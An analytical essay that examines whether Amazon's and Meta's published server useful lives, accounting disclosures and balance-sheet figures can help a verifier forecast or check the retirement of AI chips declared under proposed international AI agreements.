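# Server depreciation schedules as evidence of when AI chips will be retired

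## What a depreciation schedule records and what a chip declaration needs

Depreciation spreads the cost of a long-lived asset over the years a company expects to use it. Companies that run data centers depreciate their servers and publish the number of years they assume, called the useful life. This number has a large effect on the reported profits of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center operators (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). Most of them lengthened it to five or six years between 2020 and 2025. Amazon then shortened it for part of its fleet, citing AI, and in November 2025 investors argued over whether the longer useful lives overstate earnings.

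Much of the money these companies spend on servers now goes on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Several proposals for international AI agreements would have each party declare the AI chips it holds and where they are, and a verifier (another government or an international body) would check the declaration. Chips fail, change owners and are replaced by newer ones, so a declaration has to be updated to stay correct. People who work on these agreements therefore have reason to ask how long chips stay in service. How well a company's published useful life for its servers can predict this depends on what accountants mean by the number.

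### One server on the books

Suppose a company pays $300,000 for a server with eight accelerators, expects to use it for six years, and expects to get nothing for it afterwards. Under straight-line depreciation, which charges an equal share of the cost to each year, the company books a $50,000 expense each year. The server's net book value is the part of the cost not yet charged, which is $100,000 after four years. If the company expected to sell the old server for $30,000 (its residual value), it would spread only $270,000 over the six years. The yearly charge would be $45,000, and the net book value after four years would be $120,000.

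The schedule does not commit anyone to keeping the server for six years. If the server has no residual value and is retired without advance warning, the accounting works out as follows.

| Server retired at the end of | Depreciation in years 1–4 | Depreciation in years 5–6 | Depreciation in years 7–8 | Loss on the day of retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | $200,000 | none | none | $100,000 |
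| Year 6 | $200,000 | $100,000 | none | none |
| Year 8 | $200,000 | $100,000 | none | none |

The company charges $300,000 in total whichever row applies. Retiring the machine at year four only brings the last $100,000 forward, less whatever a buyer pays for it.

If management decides in advance to retire a server early, the extra expense starts before the server leaves. Suppose that at the end of year three, with $150,000 still on the books, the company decides to scrap the server in twelve months. It must then charge the whole $150,000 in year four, and the $100,000 above the usual charge is accelerated depreciation. The accounting firm PwC gives a similar example in its guide to the US rules. A machine bought for $32,000 has an expected life of ten years and an expected sale value of $2,000, so the normal depreciation is $3,000 a year. After four years, when the net book value is $20,000,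 the owner learns that it will use the machine for only one more year and then sell it for $5,000. The charge for that year becomes $15,000. In PwC's variant, the owner expects to sell for $21,000, which is more than the net book value, but must still charge the usual $3,000.

Retirement at year eight is much harder to see. From the start of year seven the server is fully depreciated, so it adds no depreciation expense, though it still uses electricity and needs maintenance. Its original cost of $300,000 and the $300,000 of accumulated depreciation stay in the accounts, cancelling each other out, until the company retires the machine and removes both. From the yearly depreciation charges alone, an outsider could not tell whether the server was scrapped at year six or ran for two more years.

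Companies also revise a server's assumed life while it is in use. Suppose the owner had first assumed four years, and so charged $75,000 a year. After two years the net book value is $150,000. If management now decides that the server will last six years in all, it spreads that $150,000 over the remaining four years, and the annual charge falls to $37,500. Annual profit rises by $37,500, though the server itself has not changed. Accountants call this a change in estimate, and the company does not restate the two earlier years. US rules also require the company to disclose how a change in service lives affected its income and earnings per share, if the effect is material, as PwC sets out. Revisions to server lives become public because of this requirement, usually with a dollar figure attached.

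### Who sets the useful life, and on what evidence

The glossary of the US accounting code, as quoted in *4.2 Determining the useful life and salvage value of an asset*, defines useful life as the period over which a company expects an asset "to contribute directly or indirectly to future cash flows". The definition does not mention how fast a chip is compared with its successors, or what a buyer would pay for it today. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US rules, describes depreciation as "a process of allocation, not of valuation". This phrase appears in a copy of the code attached to Hydro-Québec's *Réponses du Transporteur aux engagements pris auprès de la Régie de l’énergie* (2016), a power company's filing to its regulator about circuit breakers it had to replace early. The same few paragraphs of the code cover both circuit breakers and AI chips.

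Management estimates a server's useful life. An outside auditor then judges whether the estimate is reasonable, whether the company applied it consistently and whether it disclosed any change. The obvious evidence is the age at which earlier servers left service and the company's plans for buying new ones. The auditor does not certify that a given server will run for six years, and can accept more than one estimate as reasonable. The evidence is weakest for the chips that matter most for AI. Nvidia's H100, the accelerator that many AI companies bought in the boom after 2022, has been on sale for less than six years, so a six-year estimate for it rests on experience with other machines.

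Companies outside the United States mostly follow international standards. The one that applies here is the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment*, IAS 16 for short (the IASB is the International Accounting Standards Board). The arithmetic is the same and changes in estimate again apply only forward, but several differences bear on what an outsider can learn:

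- IAS 16 defines useful life as the period over which the owner expects an asset to be available for use, which is a little closer to a statement about the machine than the US wording about cash flows.
- The owner must review useful lives at least once a year. For tangible assets the US rules contain no explicit duty to do so each period, though PwC believes that a company should reassess whenever events call for it.
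- The owner must depreciate separately each part whose cost is significant in relation to the whole. The standard's own example is an airframe and its engines. One could imagine the same treatment for the accelerators in a server and the chassis around them.
- The standard encourages companies to disclose the original cost of fully depreciated equipment that is still in use, but does not require it.

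That last figure would be the most useful for learning how long chips actually stay in service, because it directly measures how much equipment is still in use after its depreciation schedule ends.

*Property, plant and equipment*, a commentary on the two sets of rules, adds that only IAS 16 lists criteria for setting a useful life: expected usage, wear and tear, technical or commercial obsolescence, and legal limits such as the end of a lease. Only IAS 16 has a formal list, but the FASB text that Hydro-Québec filed also mentions wear and tear, obsolescence, and maintenance and replacement policies among the factors companies consider, so the difference is smaller in practice than it sounds.

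The IASB defines useful life by an asset's utility to its present owner, who may have a policy of disposing of assets after a set time. Useful life can therefore be shorter than the time the asset is worth running. A company that sells every server after five years may correctly report a useful life of five years, even if the buyer will run the chips for another four.

### Four dates in the life of a chip

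People who argue about how long AI chips last often have different events in mind. Suppose the $300,000 server enters service at the start of 2024. Nvidia releases a faster chip in 2025. In 2027 the owner moves the server from training large models to lighter work, such as answering users' queries with a small model. The depreciation schedule ends at the end of 2029. In 2031 the owner unplugs the server for good, and only this last event is retirement in the sense that matters to a verifier.

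The release of a newer chip can change the accounts only indirectly. Management may conclude that the old chips will be retired sooner and shorten their useful life. The release may also lower the old chips' market price, and under US rules a significant fall in price requires a company to test whether it can still recover the asset's net book value. That test is lenient. According to the FASB text that Hydro-Québec filed, the company compares the net book value with the undiscounted cash it expects from using and eventually selling the asset. At the end of its third year, the server has a net book value of $150,000. Even if its resale price fell to $90,000, the company would write nothing off as long as it expected at least $150,000 in future cash. The company also runs the test on the smallest group of assets whose cash flows are largely independent of the rest, so earnings from newer servers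 in the group can make up for a shortfall from older ones.

A chip's move to lighter work is just as hard to see from outside the company. A significant adverse change in how a company uses an asset can also trigger an impairment test, but if the asset passes, the yearly depreciation charge continues as before. PwC explains that depreciation generally continues while an asset is temporarily idle, though a long idle period may show that its useful life needs to be reassessed. Under IAS 16, depreciation continues even after the owner withdraws the asset from active use, unless the asset is fully depreciated or classified as held for sale. A chip's depreciation status therefore doesn't show whether it is in storage or running around the clock.

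An outsider who knows the purchase date and the published useful life can work out in advance when the schedule will end, but not when the other events will happen. The end of the schedule is also the event least connected to what physically happens to the hardware.

When a company retires an asset, it records this by taking the asset off its books. Under IAS 16, it does so when it disposes of the asset or no longer expects any benefit from using or selling it. But disposal includes sales and donations, after which someone else may start using the chip immediately. The removal is therefore good evidence that one owner has given up the chip, but poor evidence that the chip no longer exists.

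### What verification proposals ask of a chip inventory

No international agreement of the kind discussed here is in force. The proposals for one have much in common, and most begin with a count of chips.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper, is mainly about future chips with built-in controls. For existing chips, which lack those controls, it suggests a census from chip makers' records and any government registries, followed by registration. Makers' records show how many chips left the factory. Calculating how many are still running requires subtracting the chips that have since gone out of service, and few owners publish how many they have retired.

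*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a scheme in which parties would notify an international organization of the existence, location, specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip, and would update the list regularly. They could keep data-center chips only in production facilities, data centers, storage facilities and elimination facilities, or briefly in transit between them. Old chips would therefore have a prescribed place to go at the end of their lives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar registry that tracks each chip from fabrication through deployment to destruction, and rates registry systems as feasible in the near term.

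Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, explains why errors in the list would matter. In his design, chips occasionally log a trace of the model they are training, and inspectors read the logs of a random sample of chips to check whether anyone has carried out a forbidden training run. The inspectors draw the sample from a directory of chip owners, which must stay current as owners resell or damage chips. At each inspection, they match the chip's serial number to the directory to confirm that the owner still has the chip.

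The sample grows roughly in proportion to the number of listed chips. For an owner of 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days of its end. If a tenth of the listed chips had left without notice, inspectors would find no chip in about 77 of those inspections. Each missing chip might have been scrapped or might be running in a building the inspectors don't know about. Shavit would have the verifier investigate if one owner lost a large number of chips or destroyed them beyond recognition, which he expects to be rare. But routine scrapping of an ageing generation could produce gaps of the same size every few years, so the investigators would need to know roughly what rate of loss is normal.

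*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) breaks verification into a series of subgoals, starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. The agency's inspectors face a similar problem with nuclear material. When their findings at a site are ambiguous, a common response is to redo the whole physical inventory, which the agency describes as slow and costly.

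*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has the strictest rule on disposal. It covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, so it would apply to an owner of three eight-chip H100 servers. Parties would have 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate such clusters in declared facilities. Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips would count as functional until the treaty's technical body had coordinated the certification of their destruction, and no party could destroy chips without oversight. An owner therefore couldn't remove a chip from the count by declaring it retired. The verifier would still want to know how many chips were due for destruction each year, at least so that it had enough inspectors to oversee the work.

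All of this takes a lot of cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods partly by whether they work without a country's consent or only where it grants access. Anyone can read the annual and quarterly reports that listed US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (the 10-K and 10-Q) without being granted access, but a party whose chips belong to the state or to privately held firms may publish nothing comparable.

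### Two uses for a published useful life

A verifier might use such filings to forecast retirements. If an owner bought a declared fleet of 100,000 accelerators in equal yearly batches and replaces them as they retire, about 16,700 would retire each year with a six-year service life, compared with 12,500 with an eight-year life. The difference of roughly 4,200 chips a year is about 260 times the size of the smallest cluster covered by the draft treaty's rules. The verifier could use the forecast to estimate how fast serial numbers should drop off the list and to decide when to plan inspections, but its accuracy would depend on how closely the published life matches the time chips actually stay in service.

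The other use is to check a party's claim that chips have already retired. The verifier would compare the declaration with the accounts to see, for instance, whether a company that says its chips left service years early also booked the expense that early retirement brings. The accounts are of some use as a check because the company prepared them for investors, under rules that have nothing to do with arms control. They would be weakest for chips that were already fully depreciated, because retiring those chips creates no expense to record. A mistaken forecast would mostly waste inspectors' time. Accepting a false claim of retirement is worse because the chips would stay in service undeclared, and Baker's system is designed to find undeclared chips.

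## Amazon: three longer lives and one shorter one

In 2019 Amazon expected a server to last three years. It raised this estimate to four years in 2020, five in 2022 and six in 2024. From 1 January 2025, it returned to five years for part of its equipment and gave AI as the reason. Most of this equipment serves Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business.

Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, a compilation from the company's filings, gives the effects of the changes since 2022:

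| In effect from | Change in useful life | Depreciation that year | Net result that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2022 | Servers from four years to five; networking equipment from five to six | $3.6 billion less | $2.8 billion better |
| 1 January 2024 | Servers from five years to six | $3.2 billion less | $2.5 billion better |
| 1 January 2025 | "A subset" of servers and networking equipment from six years to five | $1.4 billion more | $1.0 billion worse |

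Amazon attributed the 2022 extension to "continuous improvements in our hardware, software, and data center designs". The accounting note in its 2024 annual report, *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures*, gives the size of the 2024 extension but no reason for it. The same note announces the cut, which followed a new study of Amazon's equipment completed in the fourth quarter of 2024, less than a year after the six-year life took effect. *Amazon 2025 capex to reach 100bn AWS revenue hit 100bn in 2024*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, quotes chief financial officer Brian Olsavsky telling analysts that the study had found "an increased pace of technology development, particularly in the area of artificial intelligence".

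To see how these revisions affect a single server, suppose Amazon bought one for $300,000 on 1 January 2021 and expected it to have no resale value.

| Period | Assumed life | Charge per year | Schedule ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Four years | $75,000 | End of 2024 |
| 2022–2023 | Five years | $56,250 | End of 2025 |
| 2024 | Six years | $37,500 | End of 2026 |
| 2025, if in the subset | Five years | $75,000 | End of 2025 |

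A forecast of this server's retirement based on the published life would have changed three times in four years. If the server was outside the subset, the forecast would have stayed at the end of 2026. Outsiders couldn't tell which of the two dates applied, because Amazon has not named the equipment in the subset.

The cut is better evidence of what Amazon expects than the extensions are. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused hyperscalers of using long useful lives to overstate their earnings, but that motive can't explain a change that lowers them. On the same date as the cut, Amazon also lengthened the life of certain heavy equipment from ten years to thirteen. It expected this to add about $0.9 billion to operating income in 2025, mostly in its retail business, which is more than the $0.7 billion it expected to lose from the cut on servers it already held. That gain could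 have made the cut easier to accept. But Amazon also expected retiring some servers early to cost another $0.6 billion in 2025, so the server decisions together would still reduce operating income by more than the heavy equipment change added.

Meta lengthened the life of its servers on the same date, so Amazon's cut does not show that AI chips in general have shorter lives.

### The equipment retired early

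During 2024, mainly in the fourth quarter, Amazon decided to retire some servers and networking equipment before the end of their useful lives. This is the closest its server disclosures come to a public notice of actual retirement.

Amazon's filing describes a decision to retire the equipment that the company had not yet fully carried out, although Data Center Dynamics reported that the equipment had already been retired. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in the fourth quarter, the same amount Data Center Dynamics reported. It expected the accelerated depreciation to continue into 2025 and reduce operating income by about another $0.6 billion. Because equipment that has left the books can't be depreciated further, some of it must still have been on the books at the end of 2024, and it was probably still running.

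The timing of the removals is unclear. At the fourth quarter's rate, $0.6 billion would last about two months, but Amazon may equally have scrapped some machines at once and phased out the others over the whole of 2025. The corresponding passage in the next annual report, Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, does not mention the early retirements, so it doesn't confirm that they went ahead as planned.

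The charges allow a rough estimate of how much equipment Amazon retired early. They total about $1.5 billion, most of which should be net book value written off earlier than Amazon expected. A server three years into a six-year schedule has half its cost left to depreciate, so if the equipment was three years old, it originally cost about $3 billion. If it was five years old, a sixth was left, and the original cost was about $9 billion. All of Amazon's servers and networking equipment had cost $113.2 billion at the end of 2024, according to the property note in its next annual report, Amazon (2026). The early retirements would then be between 3 and 8 percent of the total. The true figure could fall outside this range, because the "related charges" may include costs other than depreciation and Amazon may have expected to sell some of the machines.

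A verifier could use a charge like this to test a party's claim about retirements. Suppose a company with Amazon's accounts declared that it had scrapped 200,000 accelerators that winter, all of them two years old. On the figures used earlier ($300,000 for a server with eight accelerators, depreciated over six years), each accelerator would have had a net book value of $25,000. Scrapping them would have led to a charge of $5 billion, but the company booked only $1.5 billion, so the declaration would need explaining. The test would not work for fully depreciated accelerators, and it would be weaker if the company had sold the chips for close to their book value.

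It is also unclear whether the retired equipment included any accelerators. Amazon attributes both the early retirements and the shorter life to the pace of AI development. Faster progress in AI might make old accelerators not worth running, but it might also lead Amazon to remove ordinary servers to free up power and floor space for new AI machines.

### How large the subset is

The change in useful life is more informative because Amazon published its effect every quarter in 2025. A little algebra converts these effects into an amount of equipment.

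New equipment that cost G and has no resale value depreciates by G/6 a year over a six-year life and by G/5 a year over a five-year life. The difference is G/30 a year, or G/120 a quarter, so each $1 million of extra quarterly depreciation on new equipment corresponds to $120 million of purchases.

Older equipment adds more to the yearly charge because Amazon has to spread the remaining cost over fewer years. Equipment that has been on a six-year schedule for *a* years has a net book value of G(6 − *a*)/6. With 5 − *a* years left instead of 6 − *a*, the yearly charge rises from G/6 to G(6 − *a*)/(6(5 − *a*)), an increase of G/(6(5 − *a*)). For three-year-old equipment, the increase is G/12 a year, two and a half times that for new equipment. The formula slightly overstates the increase for servers bought before 2024, which had less cost left because they spent their first years on shorter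 schedules. For a server bought in January 2022, the increase was about G/13.

In its 2024 annual report, Amazon expected the change to cost about $0.7 billion in 2025 on equipment it already held. The formula turns this into an original cost that depends on how old the equipment was:

| Age on 1 January 2025 | Implied original cost | Share of all servers and networking equipment, by cost |
|---|---|---|
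| New | $21 billion | 19 percent |
| One year | $17 billion | 15 percent |
| Two years | $13 billion | 11 percent |
| Three years | $8 billion | 7 percent |

At the end of 2024, then, the subset was probably less than a fifth of Amazon's servers and networking equipment. It could have been larger, because this calculation barely counts machines that were already about five years old. Nearly all of their remaining cost would have been charged in 2025 on either schedule. The $113.2 billion total also includes fully depreciated equipment, so the subset was a larger share of the equipment that was still being depreciated.

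The 2024 extension provides a rough check on this estimate. Adding a year to the life of all Amazon's servers saved $3.2 billion, and taking a year off the life of the existing subset was expected to cost $0.7 billion, or 22 percent as much. The two changes have a similar effect per dollar of equipment of the same age, so the subset again appears to be about a fifth of Amazon's servers by value.

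New purchases soon added to the extra depreciation, which was $217 million in the first quarter of 2025, $280 million in the second and $392 million in the third, according to Hudson Labs. Amazon gives $1.4 billion for the full year, which leaves about $0.5 billion for the fourth quarter. If equipment from before 2025 contributed its expected $0.7 billion evenly, at $175 million a quarter, the rest each quarter came from equipment acquired during the year.

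| Quarter of 2025 | Extra depreciation | Part from 2025 purchases | Implied cost of those purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $217 million | $42 million | $5 billion |
| Second | $280 million | $105 million | $13 billion |
| Third | $392 million | $217 million | $26 billion |
| Fourth | about $510 million | about $335 million | about $40 billion |

The last column shows the average amount of new equipment in the subset that was in service during each quarter. The amounts are cumulative, so the increase from the third quarter to the fourth suggests that Amazon was adding about $14 billion a quarter by the end of the year, up from about $8 billion between the first two quarters. By year-end, the equipment bought in 2025 had cost about twice as much as everything in the subset at the start of the year, or more if the older equipment was not new.

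The fourth-quarter figure is the least certain, because it depends on a full-year total that Amazon rounded to the nearest $0.1 billion. Because of the rounding alone, it could be anywhere from $34 billion to $46 billion. Splitting the $0.7 billion equally is also a guess. If the older equipment contributed $200 million in the first quarter and $150 million in the fourth, the estimates for those quarters become $2 billion and $43 billion, and the growth is even steeper.

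There is reason to think that the contribution of older equipment does shrink. When a machine in the subset turns five, its depreciation stops a year earlier than on the old schedule, so from then on the shorter life lowers depreciation. The reverse seems to have happened after the 2024 extension, when the quarterly saving fell from $897 million to $786 million and then $760 million. Servers bought in 2019 turned five that year, and Amazon now had to keep depreciating them. Over a machine's whole life the extra charges and the savings cancel out, so the method works best in the first year or so after a change.

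Purchases of $40 billion seem plausible. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) puts the company's capital spending at $89.9 billion for the first nine months of 2025, most of it for AWS. The $26 billion estimated for the third quarter is less than a third of that total. The rest could have paid for buildings, ordinary servers, warehouses and chips that Amazon had bought but not yet switched on.

The balance sheet gives a tighter comparison. The original cost of Amazon's servers and networking equipment rose by $59.3 billion during 2025, from $113.2 billion to $172.5 billion. This increase is additions minus removals, and Amazon reports only the year-end balances. If it removed $15 billion of old equipment, it added about $74 billion, and the subset's $40 billion would be a little over half of that.

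So the subset was probably less than a fifth of the old equipment and perhaps half or more of the new. Given how much of Amazon's recent spending has gone on AI, we would expect these proportions if the subset were mainly accelerators and the networking that connects them. This evidence is circumstantial, but it's much stronger than the mention of AI in Amazon's explanation, which gives a reason for the change without identifying the machines.

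### What stays hidden

Amazon's property note has a single line for servers and networking equipment, with a useful life of "five to six years". That line covers Nvidia GPUs, ordinary web servers and network switches, so it is far less detailed than a chip declaration would be.

Amazon also doesn't disclose whether the subset includes Trainium, the AI chip it designs itself. CRN lists Trainium and other custom chips among the things Amazon's capital spending pays for. New generations could displace old Trainium chips as quickly as they displace GPUs, which would favor five years. But Amazon controls the design, the software and much of the demand, so it might find it easier to keep old Trainium chips in use, which would favor the longer life. Its contracts don't settle the question. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 describes an additional $100 billion commitment from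 OpenAI over eight years, with obligations related to the performance of AWS chips. Eight years is longer than either useful life, but Amazon could serve the contract with two generations of chips, so its length is weak evidence of how long either generation will run.

The number of chips is just as uncertain. At the server price assumed above, $40 billion would buy about a million accelerators. It would buy about half a million if half the money went to networking and ordinary servers, and could buy well over a million if much of it went to Trainium chips that cost less than Nvidia's. A verifier with no other information couldn't narrow this range much.

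Amazon reports its property by business segment (North America, International and AWS), and the AWS segment covers the whole world, so the figures don't show where the chips are. Even with a perfect estimate of how many chips AWS was about to retire, inspectors would not know which data center to visit.

The accounts are also a poor guide to where old machines go. The cash-flow statement lists $3.7 billion in proceeds from sales of property and equipment in the twelve months to March 2026. But this figure covers every kind of property and includes incentives from Amazon's suppliers. It doesn't show how many used servers the company sold, or whether it sold any accelerators.

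### The position in 2026

Amazon reports no change to the useful life of its servers after the cut of January 2025, either in the annual report it filed in February 2026 or in the notes to its accounts for the first quarter of 2026. Each change since 2022 took effect on 1 January, so the annual report due in early 2027 is the natural place to look for another, though Amazon can revise its estimates at any time.

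The first-quarter notes also no longer give the effect of the 2025 change, so the quarterly figures used above stop at the end of 2025. AWS's total depreciation is a poor substitute. It reached $7.3 billion in the quarter, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, but AWS also added twice as much property and equipment as in the same quarter of 2025 ($41.5 billion against $20.5 billion). The shorter life explained only about 14 percent of the rise in AWS's depreciation between the first and third quarters of 2025, when Amazon was still publishing its effect. Without a separate figure, an outsider couldn't distinguish that effect from the growth of the fleet.

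In October 2026 Amazon gave a rare figure in chips. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is roughly 6,200 a day, or 2.25 million a year if the pace holds. At the prices assumed above, the estimate of $14 billion a quarter in late 2025 would come to about 1.5 million accelerators a year. The two figures are at least of the same order, and AWS's additions have grown a lot in between. But Jassy's figure covers only installations, so to work out how many chips Amazon has in service, a verifier would also need to know the rate at which it removes them.

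## Meta: longer lives, and how much equipment left the books

Meta's balance sheet allows a rough dollar estimate of how much old equipment leaves its books each year, though Meta doesn't publish how many chips it removes. Meta lengthened the useful life it assumes for its servers in the same month that Amazon shortened it for some of its own. Meta's chief executive has since said that the company will probably keep using GPUs after they are fully depreciated.

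### From "four to five years" to five and a half

In its annual reports for 2023 and 2024, Meta gave the useful life of its servers and network assets as four to five years. It completed a new assessment in January 2025 and raised the life of "most" of this equipment to 5.5 years, effective January 1. The change reduced 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and increased net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* quotes the passages from the filings and gives these figures.

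Meta's depreciation and amortization came to $18.6 billion in 2025, according to its earnings release (Meta, 2026). Without the extension of useful lives, the charge would have been about 16 percent higher. The extension accounts for about 4 percent of the year's $60.5 billion net income.

For a $300,000 server that Meta bought on 1 January 2023 and was depreciating over five years, the change lowers the yearly charge from $60,000 to about $51,400. The schedule now ends in mid-2028 instead of at the end of 2027.

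The $2.92 billion covers only equipment in service at the end of 2024. Servers Meta installed during 2025 also have the longer life, which lowers the yearly depreciation on each $10 billion of them from $2 billion to $1.82 billion, but the published figure excludes this saving. The method used above to estimate Amazon's new purchases therefore doesn't work for Meta.

### AI servers were part of the extension

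When Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, announced the change, she said she expected the company to use "both our non-AI and AI servers" for longer, according to the transcript of Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025). She put the new period at about five and a half years. Some secondary accounts say instead that Meta left AI servers out of the change.

The written disclosures are vaguer. Meta (2025), the earnings release from the same day, refers to "certain" servers and network assets, and the later annual report refers to "most". Neither mentions AI. Li's statement shows that the extension covered AI servers as a group, but "most" allows for exceptions, which could include a particular generation of accelerators.

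The size of the saving also suggests that Meta extended the lives of some machines by more than six months. Extending a five-year schedule to 5.5 years saves G/(10(5.5 − *a*)) a year on equipment that cost G and has been depreciated for *a* years. For two-year-old equipment, this is 2.9 percent of the original cost. The servers and network assets Meta held at the end of 2024 had cost $68.4 billion. If Meta had bought them in equal amounts over five years and kept them all on five-year schedules, the change would have saved only about $2.0 billion in 2025. The saving would have been lower for a fast-growing fleet, because it is smaller on newer equipment.

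Extending equipment's life from four years to 5.5 saves 3.75 times as much as extending the life of equipment of the same age from five years to 5.5. Savings of $2.92 billion would require between a fifth and a third of the fleet, by cost, to have been on four-year schedules, or a larger share to have been on schedules between four and five years. I would not put much weight on the exact share, but some equipment very likely gained more than six months. If that equipment included accelerators, Meta may have added as much as a year and a half to their expected lives.

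Li was also describing a plan to replace servers later. She expected to save on yearly capital spending as well as depreciation, and a longer depreciation schedule saves no cash unless the company also delays buying replacements. In a fleet of constant size, moving from five years to 5.5 would cut yearly replacements from 20 percent of the servers to about 18 percent. Her statement is therefore better evidence of when Meta intended to replace its servers than the useful life alone. The plan is hard to confirm from Meta's spending, which grew for other reasons. Meta forecast capital expenditures of $60–65 billion for 2025 and spent $72.2 billion.

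### Calculating what left the books

Accumulated depreciation rises each year by the year's charge and falls by the depreciation on whatever leaves the books. An outsider who knows the opening balance, the charge and the closing balance can work out the rest:

depreciation on removed assets = opening balance + depreciation for the year − closing balance

When a fully depreciated $300,000 server leaves the books, the removal is the full $300,000. If the same server leaves after four years of a six-year schedule, the removal is $200,000. The result is therefore a minimum for the original cost of the equipment that left.

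The balances for the end of 2024 and 2025 come from edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026), which reproduces the property table in Meta's annual report. The earlier balances come from Stock Analysis on Net. The yearly charges are the depreciation and amortization in Meta's earnings releases.

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated depreciation, start of year | 24,975 | 33,134 | 43,317 |
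| Plus depreciation and amortization | 11,178 | 15,498 | 18,616 |
| Minus accumulated depreciation, end of year | 33,134 | 43,317 | 57,326 |
| **Depreciation on removed assets** | **3,019** | **5,315** | **4,607** |

Meta therefore removed assets with about $4.6 billion of accumulated depreciation from its books in 2025. If these had all been fully depreciated servers and network equipment, they would have made up about 7 percent of such equipment that Meta held at the start of the year, by original cost.

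For 2024, a second calculation gives a similar answer. The original cost of all Meta's property rose by $34.9 billion that year. Meta added about $40.3 billion of property, of which it paid for $37.3 billion and the other $3.0 billion was an increase in unpaid bills. The difference of $5.3 billion should be the original cost of the property that left the books. It almost equals the depreciation removed, as we would expect if most of the equipment was fully depreciated. The two figures probably agree more closely than the data justify, because the additions leave out new finance leases (long leases that a company accounts for much like purchases). Including them would raise the estimated cost of the property that left.

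The calculated removals fell from 2024 to 2025, as expected from Li's announcement, but by less than they would have under a strict schedule. If Meta had retired every server at exactly five years until the end of 2024, and at 5.5 years after that, it would have retired none in the first half of 2025 and those bought in the first half of 2020 in the second half. Retirements in 2025 would have covered only six months of purchases, but the calculated removals fell by just 13 percent. Either Meta doesn't retire servers on such a strict schedule, or much of the $4.6 billion was something other than servers.

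### What else the $4.6 billion could include

Servers and network assets made up only $98.0 billion of the $233.7 billion that Meta's property had cost by the end of 2025. Accumulated depreciation is a single total for all of it. Land and construction in progress (another $54.2 billion) carry no depreciation, so they can't contribute to the calculation, but several other things can:

- **Buildings and office equipment.** Buildings had cost $55.6 billion, improvements to leased premises $8.3 billion, and other equipment $9.4 billion. If Meta closes an office and removes its fittings, the depreciation on them leaves the total just as a server's would.
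- **Sales.** Servers that Meta sells count as removals too.
- **Joint ventures.** Meta received a distribution of $2.6 billion from a venture in 2025 and paid $2.4 billion for assets it classified as held for sale. If it transferred only land and unfinished buildings, accumulated depreciation would not change. Any working equipment in such a transfer would look like a retirement.
- **Finance leases.** Meta's property included $8.2 billion of leased assets. When one of these leases ends, Meta can remove the asset while its owner leases it to someone else.
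- **Amortization.** The yearly charge includes amortization of intangible assets such as acquired technology, which doesn't add to accumulated depreciation on property. Each $100 million of it inflates the result by $100 million.
- **Write-downs.** Meta recorded impairment charges for consolidating its facilities of $2.4 billion in 2023 and $0.4 billion in 2024. Under US rules, an impaired asset's reduced book value becomes its new cost. Any accumulated depreciation that Meta cleared for this reason would count as a removal, though the asset stayed where it was.

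Nearly all of these uncertainties make the actual depreciation on retired servers smaller than the calculated figure. The main uncertainty in the other direction is early retirement, because a server retired before it is fully depreciated cost more than the depreciation removed with it.

The estimate of removals is also a small difference between large numbers, so modest errors in those numbers can change it substantially. If property depreciation in 2025 was 2 percent below the $18.6 billion used here, the estimate would fall by 8 percent. Depreciation and amortization is also growing quickly, reaching $6.0 billion in the first three months of 2026, up from $3.9 billion a year earlier, according to Meta's quarterly report.

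Chips that Meta rents from cloud companies are missing from these figures because they are on those companies' books. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to the same quarterly accounts, lists $237.7 billion of contractual commitments that Meta can't cancel, mostly for outside cloud capacity and for its own servers, data centers and consumer hardware. A verifier would need the cloud companies' accounts to learn when the rented chips would retire.

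### How long the removed servers had lasted

A removal rate of 7 percent a year implies a service life of about 15 years only if the fleet stays the same size. Meta's has grown fast, and the servers that left in 2025 came from years when it bought far fewer.

A simple model corrects for this. If purchases grow by a fraction *g* each year and every server stays in the fleet for *L* years, the share that leaves each year is *g*/((1 + *g*)<sup>*L*</sup> − 1). Solving for *L* gives the service lives below. The last column assumes that about a third of the $4.6 billion was unrelated to servers.

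| Yearly growth in purchases | Service life if $4.6 billion was servers | Service life if $3 billion was servers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 7.6 years | 9.4 years |
| 30 percent | 6.5 years | 7.8 years |
| 40 percent | 5.8 years | 6.9 years |

All six estimates are above 5.5 years, which is weak evidence that Meta keeps servers longer than it depreciates them. But the model assumes that the servers were fully depreciated when they left the books and that purchases grew steadily, and neither is certain. If the servers were only 80 percent depreciated, the 6.5 years in the middle row would become 5.8. A verifier could not use this calculation to tell whether Meta's policy is to replace servers at six years or at eight.

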